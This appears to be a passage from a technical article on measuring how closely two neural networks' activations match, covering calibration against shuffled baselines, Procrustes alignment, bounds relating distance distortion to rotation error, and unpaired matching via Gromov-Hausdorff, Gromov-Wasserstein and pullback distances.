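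Suppose two networks have an ε of 25% with the real pairing and at least 38% in each of 999 shuffles. They pass the permutation test with p = 0.001. If 60 of 500 disjoint pairs have an error above a tolerance of 5%, they fail the equivalence test by a wide margin. Their activations are related but not close to isometric. A claim of near-isometry requires passing both tests, because the unrelated 4,096-dimensional sets pass the equivalence test but fail the permutation test.

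With real models too, p-values can stay low under very strict distance matching, even when little agreement remains. You et al. compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, weighting shared neighbours by how well their distances matched. Their moderate setting cut the average calibrated score to 5.8% of its unweighted value, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly better than shuffled data. At a setting 100 times stricter, 89.7% of the pairs still did.

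*Back into Plato's Cave* reports that, among 15 million items, a vision model and a language model shared on average only 0.8% of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give less than one in a million, so the relation is clear even though almost all their neighbours differ.

### Recalibrating the evidence for convergence

Null baselines matter most when researchers compare scores across models of different sizes. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation as they become more capable, rests partly on such comparisons. Gröger and colleagues repeated them with calibrated scores. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 captioned images and took the best layer pair for each of the 204 combinations. The shuffled baseline also used the best layer pair.

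The table shows how strongly each score was correlated with the capability of the language model.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Larger models tend to have wider layers, which raise CKA and Procrustes similarity even between unrelated sets. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) at any width, so calibration barely affected the overlap scores. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, which they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

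Their strictest test of short distances used a version of CKA that counts only very close points. The raw scores were near 1, which looks like almost perfect agreement, but shuffled data scored just as high for most pairs of models. On ordinary CKA, all 204 pairs scored significantly better than chance. Calibration therefore cast doubt on whether the overall match grows with capability, but left good evidence that some match exists. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that part of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation. This fits the loss of the capability trend better than it fits the 204 significant results.

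Shi and colleagues dispute what the lost trend means. They point out that the chance level of CKA rises with the participation ratio, and that the layer with the highest chance level, which need not be the layer that matches best, largely sets the threshold for the whole search. If the threshold grows faster than the best score, calibration can remove or reverse a trend. They measured the trend in four families of language models, using the rank correlation between model size and CKA.

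| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

At a fixed depth, either the middle or the last layer, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. Shi and colleagues therefore regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question. Their evidence is limited because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The trends also depended on preprocessing. For BLOOMZ at middle depth, switching to plain unit-length scaling changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92.

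The two studies also conflict on a version of CKA whose expected value under shuffling is zero. By Shi and colleagues' explanation, calibration should hardly affect this measure's trend, and in their four model families the trend changed by at most 0.06. Gröger and colleagues saw the trend fall from 0.65 to −0.01. The results aren't directly comparable, because Gröger and colleagues pooled models from different families, while Shi and colleagues measured trends within each family.

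You et al. object to the contrast between local and overall structure. They compared models' minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the least total link length. After calibration, the share of links common to two models also tended to rise with model size, which they interpret as convergence beyond local neighbourhoods. But Shi et al. found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little independent evidence about the overall arrangement.

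Relative ε can mislead in the same way as CKA. If larger models' activations vary in more directions, ε will fall with model size even between unrelated networks. A calibrated score alone may not show whether the match or the baseline changed, so a study of model size should report both ε and its shuffled baseline for every pair of models.

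## Finding the rotation, and when a small ε guarantees one

Computing ε doesn't show which direction in network B corresponds to a given direction in network A, so carrying a vector from one network to the other requires finding a rotation. Maystre and colleagues, for example, want one to combine embedding models whose vectors are not aligned. Procrustes alignment finds the best rotation or reflection for the recorded inputs, but a small ε doesn't by itself guarantee a good fit.

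### Procrustes alignment step by step

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of the two networks, with one row per input and one column per neuron. If the widths differ, the simplest fix is to pad the narrower network's vectors with zeros, which leaves every distance unchanged. For example, each vector from a 768-neuron layer needs 256 zeros to match a width of 1,024. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* also allows reducing both matrices to the same number of principal components, which discards some of the variance.

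1. Subtract each set's mean from its vectors, so that only a rotation or reflection remains to be found.
2. Compute the matrix XᵀY, whose entry in row j and column k measures how neuron j of A and neuron k of B vary together.
3. Compute its singular value decomposition, XᵀY = UDVᵀ. Here U and V are orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly with a reflection), and D is diagonal with non-negative entries called singular values.
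4. Set Q = UVᵀ. The aligned version of xᵢ is xᵢQ.
5. Measure the gap ‖xᵢQ − yᵢ‖ for each input.

Arias-Castro, Javanmard and Pelletier (2019), in *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration*, give this solution. To see why it works, expand the total squared gap:

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 trace(QᵀXᵀY).

Only the last term depends on Q. Substituting UDVᵀ for XᵀY turns the trace into trace(WD), where W = VᵀQᵀU is orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is at most the sum of the singular values. It equals that sum when W is the identity, which happens when Q = UVᵀ.

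The two triangles from the first section have sides 3, 4 and 5 in one network and 3.1, 4 and 4.8 in the other, so ε is 0.2. If we draw both with their sides of length 3 and 3.1 along the horizontal axis, the best alignment turns the first triangle by about 3.3 degrees. The three gaps are then 0.11, 0.12 and 0.11, with a root mean square of 0.114. The rotation fits well here because every gap is smaller than ε.

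The gaps should be measured on inputs that were not used to fit Q. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, while 1,000 activation vectors of that width contain only 4.1 million numbers. In the extreme case, if each network maps 1,000 inputs to mutually perpendicular unit vectors, some rotation maps one set exactly onto the other, however the vectors are paired. That exact fit is no evidence that the rotation will match the networks' vectors for a new input. A researcher can fit the two means and Q on half of the inputs and measure the gaps on the other half. First reducing both sets of vectors to a few dozen principal components, also computed from the fitting half, leaves far fewer parameters to fit.

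The number of inputs affects the measured distance between networks even in large samples. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* compared image networks by treating every position in a layer's output as a separate neuron, which makes the vectors very long. The distance was still rising at 10,000 images, so smaller samples made the networks look more alike than they were.

### A distance between networks

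Like the smallest ε, the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality if both sets are centred and the inputs are fixed. It is zero exactly when a rotation or reflection aligns the centred sets perfectly. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* calls such distances shape metrics and proves these properties for a family of alignments. The proof requires every permitted alignment to preserve distances and to have an inverse that is also permitted. Rotations, reflections and reorderings of the neurons all qualify.

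Fitting a separate scale factor to each pair of networks makes the comparison asymmetric, because stretching A to fit B isn't equivalent to shrinking B to fit A. Dividing each centred matrix by its own norm beforehand restores the symmetry. The paper also defines an angular version, arccos(s/(‖X‖ ‖Y‖)), where s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. For the two triangles, this angle is about 2.7 degrees.

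The triangle inequality matters when clustering many networks, since two networks both close to a third should be close to each other. Common similarity scores don't guarantee this. The paper tested a score based on average canonical correlation, which compares two sets after allowing linear maps of both. Of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions, 17 violated the triangle inequality with some third region, as did 10,128 of 100,000 pairs of image networks with some third network. Taking the arccosine of the average correlation removes the violations. The rank correlation used in representational similarity analysis also violated the inequality for 14 of the 1,128 brain-region pairs.

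### From rotation to ε, and from ε to rotation

If a rotation leaves only small gaps, ε must also be small. When no gap exceeds g, replacing xᵢQ and xⱼQ with yᵢ and yⱼ moves each point by at most g, so the distance between them changes by at most 2g. Therefore ε is at most twice the largest gap. In the triangle example, the largest gap is 0.12, which gives a bound of 0.24, slightly above the true ε of 0.2.

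The reverse implication is harder. The Hyers–Ulam theorem, in the final form that Väisälä gives, applies to a map f from one whole Hilbert space onto another. If f sends the origin to the origin and changes no distance by more than ε, then some rotation or reflection stays within 2ε of f at every point, regardless of the number of dimensions.

A map of the line to itself shows why the constant 2 can't be lowered. Let f send 0 to 0, ε to −ε, and every other number x to x − ε. It changes no distance by more than ε. The only rigid maps of the line that fix 0 are x and −x. The map x differs from f by 2ε at the point ε, and the error of −x grows without bound away from the origin. If the rigid map may also shift the origin, the bound improves to √2·ε.

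The proof relies on points arbitrarily far away. The rigid map's value at x is the limit of f(2x)/2, f(4x)/4, f(8x)/8, and so on. The error in a distance never exceeds ε, so after division by 2ⁿ it approaches zero, and the limiting map preserves distances exactly. This argument doesn't apply to a set of a thousand activation vectors, because the set has a fixed diameter.

The condition that f reaches every point of the second space also matters. Väisälä gives a map from the line into the plane that sends x to (x, √(2ε|x|)). With ε = 0.02, the curve has height 2 at x = 100 and height 20 at x = 10,000. No distance changes by more than 0.02, but the curve moves arbitrarily far from every straight line in the plane. This can't happen if both spaces have the same finite number of dimensions. A network whose vectors spread into extra directions can therefore be ε-isometric to another network for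 a small ε, even though no rotation closely aligns the two.

### Three points and a square root

The same problem appears with three points and no infinite line. Suppose network A maps three inputs to the two ends and the midpoint of a segment of length D. Network B does the same but moves the middle point a distance h at right angles to the segment. The end points stay D apart. By Pythagoras, the other two distances grow from D/2 to √(D²/4 + h²), an increase of about h²/D.

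| D | h | ε | Largest gap under the best rigid map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Any rigid map sends A's three points to a straight line. The largest gap is smallest when that line runs at half the height, h/2 from every point of B. The gap is therefore about ½√(εD), so cutting ε a hundredfold cuts it only tenfold, and no constant multiple of ε can bound the gap for all sets. Majhi (2026) works out the constants for this example in *A constant-factor approximation of the Gromov–Hausdorff distance in the plane* and credits the example to a 2001 paper by Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä. Procrustes alignment minimises the sum of the squared gaps instead of the largest gap, so it puts the line at a third of the height, with gaps of h/3, 2h/3 and h/3.

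Activation vectors have many unused directions in which this could happen. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that B copies A but adds to each vector a component in its own direction, which A doesn't use. If each component has length 1 and the vectors in A are at least 10 apart, no distance grows by more than 0.1, so ε can be 0.1. But if the inputs far outnumber the directions in which A's vectors vary, the typical gap between corresponding vectors stays close to 1 even after the best rotation, which is about ten times ε.

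### The general bound for bounded sets

The first theorem for bounded sets gave a weak bound. Fickett showed in 1981 that any ε-isometry of a bounded set in n dimensions is within 27ε^(1/2ⁿ) of an exact isometry, as Jung (2021) recounts in *Hyers-Ulam stability of isometries on bounded domains*. For a set of diameter 1 in three dimensions, this bound is smaller than the diameter only when ε is less than about four trillionths.

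Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä replaced this with a square-root bound. Let r be ε divided by the diameter. If r is at most 1, some rigid map sends every point to within cₙ√r diameters of its partner, where the constant cₙ depends only on the number of dimensions n. The three-point example shows that the square root can't be improved in general.

The constant is large even in low dimensions. Nelson and colleagues, who apply the theorem to trained networks, give c₃ ≈ 18.8, so in three dimensions the bound is below one diameter only when r is less than 1/18.8², or about 0.3%. To guarantee gaps of at most a tenth of the diameter, r must be below 0.003%. A measured relative ε of 5% gives a bound of about 4.2 diameters, which is useless because moving one set on top of the other leaves smaller gaps than that.

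### Sets that are thick in every direction

A better bound, proportional to ε instead of √ε, holds for sets that aren't nearly flat. The thickness of a set is its smallest width in any direction, so a long, thin rectangle has a thickness equal to its short side. If the thickness is at least some fixed fraction of the diameter, and both sets lie in a space of n dimensions, then some rigid map sends every point to within cε of its partner, where c depends on that fraction and on n.

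Väisälä uses four points to show that a small ε doesn't guarantee an equally small gap after alignment when the set is thin. Let A place four inputs at the corners of a rectangle of length 1 and height t: (0, 0), (0, t), (1, 0) and (1, t). B places the first three at the same points but the last at (1, −t). Only one distance changes, from 1 to √(1 + 4t²), so ε is about 2t², or 0.02 for t = 0.1. However, the pair on the right is upside down relative to the pair on the left, and the root mean square gap after Procrustes alignment is 0.07.

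Unlike the lifted midpoint, this failure needs no extra dimension. It could also arise in a language model. Suppose the left pair represents sentences about law and the right pair sentences about cooking. Both networks arrange the sentences within each topic identically, and the topics are far apart, so ε is small. But B reflects one topic relative to the other, so no single rotation fits both. Each topic aligns perfectly when Procrustes is run on it separately, which reveals the cause.

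For finite sets, thickness is sufficient but not necessary. Väisälä describes a right triangle with legs of length 1 and t. The triangle becomes flatter as t shrinks, but its gap stays within 8ε for every t up to 1. The rectangle differs because its fourth corner is far from the short side that has to fix its orientation, so a small uncertainty in that orientation becomes an error at the corner.

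In a layer of width 4,096, any set of 1,000 activation vectors has zero thickness, because 1,000 points span at most 999 dimensions. We can rotate each set into a space of 999 dimensions, where its thickness may be positive, but the constant then depends on n = 999. Such constants grow with n even in the best case, a solid ball, which is equally thick in every direction and for which the theorem holds with c = 10n^(3/2).

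| Dimensions | c for a ball | Relative ε at which the bound equals one diameter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 4,096 | 2.6 million | 0.00004% |

### Why the constant has to grow with dimension

Eva Matoušková proved that n cannot be removed from these constants. For any t > 0, in a space with enough dimensions, there is a map that changes every distance by a factor of at most 1 + t but differs from every rigid map by at least 1/√2 somewhere in the ball of radius 1. That gap is about 35% of the ball's diameter. The relative ε on that ball is at most t, so it can be as small as we like while the gap remains at least 1/√2.

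The construction Väisälä describes starts with a spiral map of the plane, which rotates each point at distance r from the origin by an angle of π/2 + t·log r. Two points at similar distances from the origin turn by almost the same angle, so the distance between them barely changes, but points at very different distances can turn by very different angles. The full map applies this spiral in m = 2ᴺ separate planes, which takes n = 2ᴺ⁺¹ dimensions. N has to exceed π/(t·log 2) so that moving in or out by a factor of 2ᴺ changes the angle by more than half a turn.

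The map then bends an m-dimensional subspace so much that its image contains n mutually perpendicular unit vectors. A rigid map would keep the subspace flat, and no flat subspace of n/2 dimensions can pass close to all n vectors.

The formula for N shows how wide a layer would have to be for this construction.

| Distortion t | Smallest N | Width n |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2,048 |
| 40% | 12 | 8,192 |
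| 30% | 16 | 131,072 |
| 10% | 46 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1% | 454 | about 10¹³⁷ |

At a width of 4,096, the construction needs a distortion of more than 41%, so it doesn't apply to two layers with a relative ε of 5%, although some other map might cause a similar failure in fewer dimensions. The positive theorem for balls is useful at this width only for distortions below 0.00004%. Neither result shows what happens at the values of ε that researchers are likely to measure.

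### A bound from the data

Arias-Castro and colleagues prove a bound that uses the actual sets instead of a worst case over all sets of a given dimension. It needs two numbers. Let g be the norm of XXᵀ − YYᵀ, the difference between the two tables of dot products, and let s be the smallest singular value of X. After centring, s is √m times the standard deviation of A's vectors in the direction where they vary least, for m inputs. If g is at most s²/2, then

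smallest ‖XQ − Y‖ ≤ (1 + √2)·g/s.

For the two triangles, g is 1.14 and s is 1.92, so the condition holds because g is less than s²/2, which is 1.85. The bound on the total gap is 2.41 × 1.14/1.92, or 1.43. Dividing by √3 gives a root mean square gap of at most 0.83, about seven times the true value of 0.114.

If the condition fails, the more general form g/s + d^(1/4)·√g still applies, where d is the number of dimensions. The second term restores the √g dependence for flat sets. Maystre and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, √g, without requiring centred vectors or a minimum variance. The next table shows results for three of this section's examples, as percentages of the first set's diameter. To apply the theorem to the lifted midpoint, we must take the lifted set as X, because s would otherwise be zero.

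| Sets | ε | Root mean square gap | Bound on that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two triangles | 4% | 2.3% | 17% |
| Segment with its midpoint lifted by h = D/10 | 1% | 4.7% | 10% |
| Rectangle with t = 0.1 and one corner moved | 2% | 7% | 20% |

The triangles have the largest ε of the three pairs and the smallest gap. Ranking the pairs by ε alone would put the triangles last, although they are the only pair that a rotation aligns to within ε.

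A researcher can get a bound from ε alone, without the full tables of distances. Väisälä, in *Isometric approximation property of unbounded sets*, shows how to turn an error in distances into an error in dot products. If one input sits at the origin in both networks, the dot product of two other vectors x and y changes by at most 2ε(‖x‖ + ‖y‖ + ε). For centred sets, a similar calculation shows that g is at most about mεΔ, where Δ is the diameter. Substituting this into the theorem gives a root mean square gap of at most about 2.4·ε·Δ/ω, where ω is the smallest standard deviation in any direction. This bound requires relative ε to be below about ½(ω/Δ)². It is calculated by combining the two results and is not a published theorem.

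Real activations rarely meet that condition. In Cain's digits network, the standard deviations ranged from 0.12 to 6.05. The diameter is at least twice the largest standard deviation, or 12.1, so relative ε would have to be below about 0.005%. Dropping the directions with the least variance from both sets raises ω and makes the condition easier to meet, but the bound then covers only the remaining directions. The theorem also requires at least as many inputs as dimensions, so a wide layer needs this reduction anyway.

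All these bounds allow for errors in different distances that reinforce each other, whereas independent random errors would largely cancel. Vishwanath and Arias-Castro (2025), in *Minimax Optimality of Classical Scaling Under General Noise Conditions*, study how accurately points can be reconstructed from noisy squared distances. For a fixed number of dimensions, the root mean square error falls in proportion to 1/√m as the number of points m grows, so four times as many points halve it. The error for two networks is unlikely to fall this fast, because one misplaced activation vector changes all its distances at once, so the errors in those distances are not independent.

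### Reporting both numbers

The theorems guarantee very little at realistic values of ε, so running the alignment and measuring the gap is better than inferring the gap from ε. The report should give ε together with the root mean square gap and the largest gap on held-out inputs, all divided by the same diameter. The shuffled baseline from the previous section also applies here, with a new rotation fitted to each shuffle.

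The root mean square gap, r, also limits how many inputs can be badly aligned. Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that the share of inputs with a gap above δ is at most (r/δ)². If r is 2% of the diameter, at most 4% of the inputs can have a gap above 10% of the diameter.

If ε is small but the gap is large, the likely cause is either small components in directions that only one network uses or groups of inputs that match separately but not together. Aligning each group on its own distinguishes between these two causes. A large ε with a small root mean square gap usually comes from a few misplaced inputs.

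## Comparing two networks when the pairing of inputs is unknown

The steps so far require knowing which activation vectors come from the same input, but sometimes this pairing is unknown. Two hospitals might train models on their own patients and share only the vectors. A linguist might have word vectors for two languages but no dictionary, which is the problem in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (2018). *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has obtained a database of text embeddings but can't run the closed model that produced them.

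The problem is easier if both networks processed the same inputs and only the order was lost, because a correct pairing then exists. If they processed different inputs from the same source, a vector may have no exact partner, and the researcher can only match vectors for similar inputs.

### The smallest ε over all matchings

One approach is to search all correspondences between the two sets of activation vectors for the smallest ε. A correspondence pairs every vector in each set with at least one vector in the other. Its ε is the largest value of | ‖x − x′‖ − ‖y − y′‖ | over any two matched pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′). The Gromov-Hausdorff distance between the sets is half the smallest ε that any correspondence achieves.

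The factor of one half comes from an equivalent definition, which *Approximating Gromov-Hausdorff Distance in Euclidean Space* (Majhi, Vitter and Wenk, 2019) also gives. Suppose we place both sets in one space, without changing any distance within either set, so that every point lies within g of a point in the other set. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is the smallest g for which this is possible. If we match points that lie within g of each other, the distance between two points in one set differs from the distance between their matches by at most 2g. The common space doesn't have to be Euclidean, so this definition allows more freedom than rotating one set onto the other.

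When activations are paired, the pairing is a correspondence, so the Gromov-Hausdorff distance is at most ε/2. For the two triangles with sides 3, 4, 5 and 3.1, 4, 4.8, the pairing gives an ε of 0.2. No other matching gives a smaller ε, so the distance is 0.1.

A small Gromov-Hausdorff distance shows that two sets have similar shapes, but not that the same inputs occupy corresponding positions, because the matching with the smallest ε can differ from the true pairing. In the earlier six-input example, all distances were equal except for three slightly closer pairs: 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 in network A, and 2–3, 4–5 and 6–1 in network B. The true pairing has an ε of 0.1. Matching input 1 in A with input 2 in B, 2 with 3, and so on until 6 with 1 gives an ε of 0. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is therefore 0, although no input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks.

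Searching for a matching also makes the shuffled baseline useless, because the search undoes any shuffle. Random vectors with the same covariance as the activations still work as a baseline if they go through the same search.

### When many-to-one matching is better

In an example adapted from Majhi, network A maps four inputs to the points 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and network B maps four inputs to 0, 1, 2 and 10. A's inputs might be two sentences about law and two about cooking, and B's might be three about law and one about cooking.

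A good correspondence matches 0 with 0, 1 with both 1 and 2, and both 10 and 11 with 10. Its largest error is 2, because the points 1 and 11 in A are 10 apart, while their partners 2 and 10 in B are 8 apart. This error is ε. No correspondence has a smaller largest error, so the Gromov-Hausdorff distance is 1.

A one-to-one matching has to send three of A's points to B's cluster of three. Any three points in A include two that are at least 10 apart, but the points in B's cluster are at most 2 apart, so every one-to-one matching has an ε of at least 8. As the gaps within the clusters shrink, the best correspondence's ε falls towards 0, while the best one-to-one matching's ε approaches 10.

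### Why the best matching is hard to find

Two sets of 1,000 vectors have about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ one-to-one matchings, so no program can try them all. For general metric spaces, even a rough answer is hard to compute. *Computing the Gromov-Hausdorff Distance for Metric Trees* (Agarwal, Fox and colleagues, 2015) proves that approximating the Gromov–Hausdorff distance to within any factor below 3 is NP-hard, even when both spaces are trees with distances measured along their branches. No algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein* (Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen, 2026) proves a similar result for one-to-one matchings and any factor below 2.

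Euclidean distances have more structure that an algorithm can use. For points on a line, Majhi and colleagues show that shifting and possibly reflecting one set gives an answer within a factor of 5/4. For points in the plane, Majhi found a polynomial-time algorithm with a constant factor only in 2026. That constant is just under 356, so if the algorithm returns a matching with an ε of 35.6, the smallest possible ε could be as low as about 0.1. The number of operations grows roughly with the sixth power of the total number of points, which is about 6 × 10¹⁹ for two sets of 1,000. Activation vectors also have far more than two dimensions.

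One shortcut is to rotate one set onto the other and match nearest neighbours. If every point ends up within g of a point in the other set, this matching has an ε of at most 2g, so a good fit proves that the best ε is small. A poor fit is inconclusive, because two sets can have a tiny ε and still stay much further apart under every rigid map, as the lifted midpoint example showed. The shortcut can therefore overestimate the best ε by any factor.

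Majhi's algorithm avoids this problem by working locally. It tries every pair of partners from the second set for the two points of the first set that are furthest apart. The right pair fixes every other point's position along the line between them to within a small multiple of ε, leaving only its height above or below that line uncertain. The algorithm matches heights within short stretches of the line, and can reflect each stretch separately. It then chooses a consistent set of reflections. A single reflection for the whole set wouldn't be enough, just as no single rotation fits two topics when one network mirrors one of them.

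### Cheap lower bounds

Proving that two sets don't match is much easier than proving that they do. *The Gromov-Hausdorff distance between ultrametric spaces* (2021) notes that many lower bounds on this distance can be computed in polynomial time. The simplest is half the difference between the two sets' diameters.

*Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* (2019) explains a topological lower bound on ε that is used in research on word vectors. For each network's set of activation vectors, we connect any two points within t of each other and gradually increase t from zero. Each point starts as its own cluster, and the clusters merge until only one remains. We list the values of t at which clusters merge, then match the two networks' lists so that the largest difference between matched values is as small as possible. That difference is a lower bound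 on ε, because changing every distance by at most ε shifts each merge by at most ε.

In the four-point example, clusters merge at 1, 1 and 9 in A, and at 1, 1 and 8 in B. This gives a lower bound of 1 on the best ε, whose true value is 2. The bound can also be 0 even when the difference is large. For example, four points spaced 1 apart on a line merge at 1, 1 and 1, and so do the corners of a square with sides of length 1. But the points on the line have a diameter of 3 and the corners of the square have a diameter of 1.41, so the best ε is at least 1.59.

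Several papers, including the one by Vulić and colleagues, report this bound as the "Gromov-Hausdorff distance". *Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low-Resource Languages using Graph Matching via Optimal Transport* (2022) lists values under this name for 16 languages compared with English, from 0.17 for French to 0.68 for Estonian. The rank correlation between these values and another measure of similarity in shape was only 0.43. When such values are lower bounds, a high value is evidence of a mismatch, but a low value is only weak evidence of a match.

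### Averaging over soft matchings

The Gromov-Wasserstein problem replaces the maximum error with an average, and lets each point divide its weight among several partners. Let aᵢⱼ be the distance between points i and j in the first set, and bₖₗ the distance between points k and l in the second. With squared errors, the problem is to choose weights πᵢₖ ≥ 0 that minimise

Σ (aᵢⱼ − bₖₗ)² πᵢₖ πⱼₗ,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. The weights leaving each point must add up to that point's share of its set, usually 1/n for n points, and the same applies to the weights arriving at each point in the other set.

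Because of these shares, the size of each cluster matters. In the four-point example, each cluster holds half of A's weight, but one cluster holds three quarters of B's. A quarter of the weight therefore has to move between clusters. A correspondence avoids this by matching several points to one. The method works best when both samples have similar proportions of each kind of input.

Averaging doesn't make the problem easy. *Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (Kravtsova, 2024) shows that the problem is non-convex for any two finite sets, so a matching that no small change improves may still be far from the best. Researchers had often described the problem as NP-hard, but Breitung and colleagues gave the first formal proof that they know of. *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (Soh, 2026) gives a more elementary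 proof for squared errors. The proof turns the question of whether a road network allows a round trip through every town exactly once into a Gromov-Wasserstein problem.

A solver can get stuck at a wrong matching even with only three points. Suppose both networks place the same inputs at 0, 4 and 10 on a line. The correct matching has no error. The reversed matching, which pairs 0 with 10, 4 with 4 and 10 with 0, changes two distances by 2 and has an average squared error of 1.8. If a solver moves gradually from the reversed matching to the correct one, the average squared error rises to 23 at the halfway point, where each end point is split equally between both ends of the other set. A solver that takes only small steps that reduce the error will therefore stay at the reversed matching.

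Soh notes that the common solvers can generally guarantee only local or approximate solutions. Semidefinite relaxations often find the best solution and prove that it is the best, but require much more computation. In *RankAlign* (2026), a standard Gromov-Wasserstein solver performed close to chance when matching image classes between vision and language models. So did an unpaired version of Procrustes alignment, which matched at most 4% of classes correctly with the vision models CLIP and DeiT.

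### Why two models need not share Euclidean distances

Even a perfect solver will fail if the two models place the same data at different distances. Suppose model A encodes three images by their brightness, at 0, 0.5 and 1, while model B encodes them by the square of their brightness, at 0, 0.25 and 1. Each model's decoder can reconstruct the images perfectly from its vectors. But the middle image is equally far from the other two in A and three times as far from one as from the other in B, so no rotation or scale factor can make the two sets of vectors match.

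Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, argue that unpaired methods usually assume a Euclidean or spherical geometry that the data don't determine. They instead use the pullback distance, which is the length of the shortest path between two vectors. A path's length is the sum of the changes in the decoded image over small steps along the path. A small step dz has length ‖J dz‖, where J is the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each coordinate of the vector. In the brightness example, both models pass through the same images on the way from dark to bright, so their pullback distances are equal.

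The theory's main assumptions are that the data lie near a smooth, connected and bounded surface (which the paper calls a manifold) in the space of possible data, and that each model gives every point on this surface its own vector through a mapping that is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Pullback distance then equals the length of the shortest path along the data surface, whatever the model's architecture or training objective.

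Any two models that meet these assumptions are therefore exactly isometric in pullback distance, so a small ε in that distance is not evidence that training gave them similar Euclidean geometry. Pullback distance is still useful for recovering the pairing, after which a researcher can compute the ordinary ε.

### Symmetry decides whether the alignment is unique

Suppose the data are spread evenly over a sphere. Any rotation of the sphere preserves distances and the density of the data, so we can't tell from unpaired samples which rotation aligns two models. If the data are concentrated around one point, the only remaining ambiguities are rotations about the axis through that point and reflections in planes containing it. Adding two smaller concentrations in suitable places removes these ambiguities.

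Syrota and colleagues prove in general that the alignment is unique exactly when the data have no symmetry, meaning that only the identity map of the data surface preserves both its distances and the distribution of the data. They also prove that asymmetry is typical, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change to the density can remove every symmetry, and a sufficiently small change to a density without symmetries can't create one.

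Non-unique alignment is a problem for methods that assume a spherical geometry. Contrastive training can give two models the same distances, but it also pushes their vectors towards an even spread over the sphere, the most symmetric arrangement. In that limit, the models share a geometry, but more than one alignment matches their vectors.

If both models processed the same inputs in an unknown order, the pairing can be recovered even when the underlying distribution is symmetric. The pairwise distances in a random sample are almost certainly all different, so with three or more points, only one matching preserves every distance. This result assumes exact pullback distances and a solver that finds the best matching.

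### Experiments with pullback distances

Syrota and colleagues' method first solves a convex problem, in which every local minimum is global. This step matches vectors from the two models that have similar distributions of distances to the other vectors in their own model. From that solution, the method moves in stages to the full Gromov-Wasserstein problem. It then trains two small neural networks to map each model's vectors to the other's, and refines them on pairs of vectors that are each other's nearest neighbours.

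They tested the method on variational autoencoders, which are image models with an encoder and a decoder. During training, a chosen distribution called the prior influences how the vectors are arranged. For the table, they aligned the two models using a separate set of 3,000 images for each model, or 7,500 for the face dataset CelebA. The figures show how often the method then ranked an image's own vector first among those of 10,000 test images, or 19,962 for CelebA.

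| Dataset and priors | Syrota and colleagues' method | Best other unpaired method | Rigid map fitted to the true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, both Gaussian | 96.7% | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| MNIST, different | 95.5% | 57.1% | 51.2% |
| FashionMNIST, both Gaussian | 71.9% | 71.0% | 78.2% |
| FashionMNIST, different | 87.1% | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| CelebA, both Gaussian | 80.4% | 56.7% | 99.3% |
| CelebA, different | 81.8% | 75.7% | 99.0% |

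On MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), pullback distances helped most when the two models had different priors. The models' pullback distances correlated above 0.97, while their Euclidean distances correlated at only 0.71 and 0.61. Even a rigid map fitted to the true pairs did poorly, so a better search for a rotation wouldn't have helped. When both models encoded the same images in an unknown order, the new method correctly matched at least 99% of them. Using Euclidean distances for the matching step reduced this to 35.3% on MNIST and 67.9% on FashionMNIST for models with different priors.

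The CelebA results show a different problem. A rigid map fitted to the true pairs was almost perfect, so the models' Euclidean geometries agreed. But faces are nearly symmetric, so flipping every photograph from left to right hardly changes the dataset. The method succeeded in 28 of 35 trials. In each of the seven failures, it matched 87% to 99% of faces with their mirror images and at most 11% with themselves. Gromov-Wasserstein matching without the convex starting point failed in ten trials.

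In another experiment, two models of gene activity were trained on separate sets of lung cells, with no cells in common. The method found the exact partner of up to 38% of 10,000 new cells, compared with 0.01% expected by chance, and identified the right cell type for about nine in ten. It failed in most trials when it used Euclidean distances. These results support the claim that models can be aligned even if they share no training examples.

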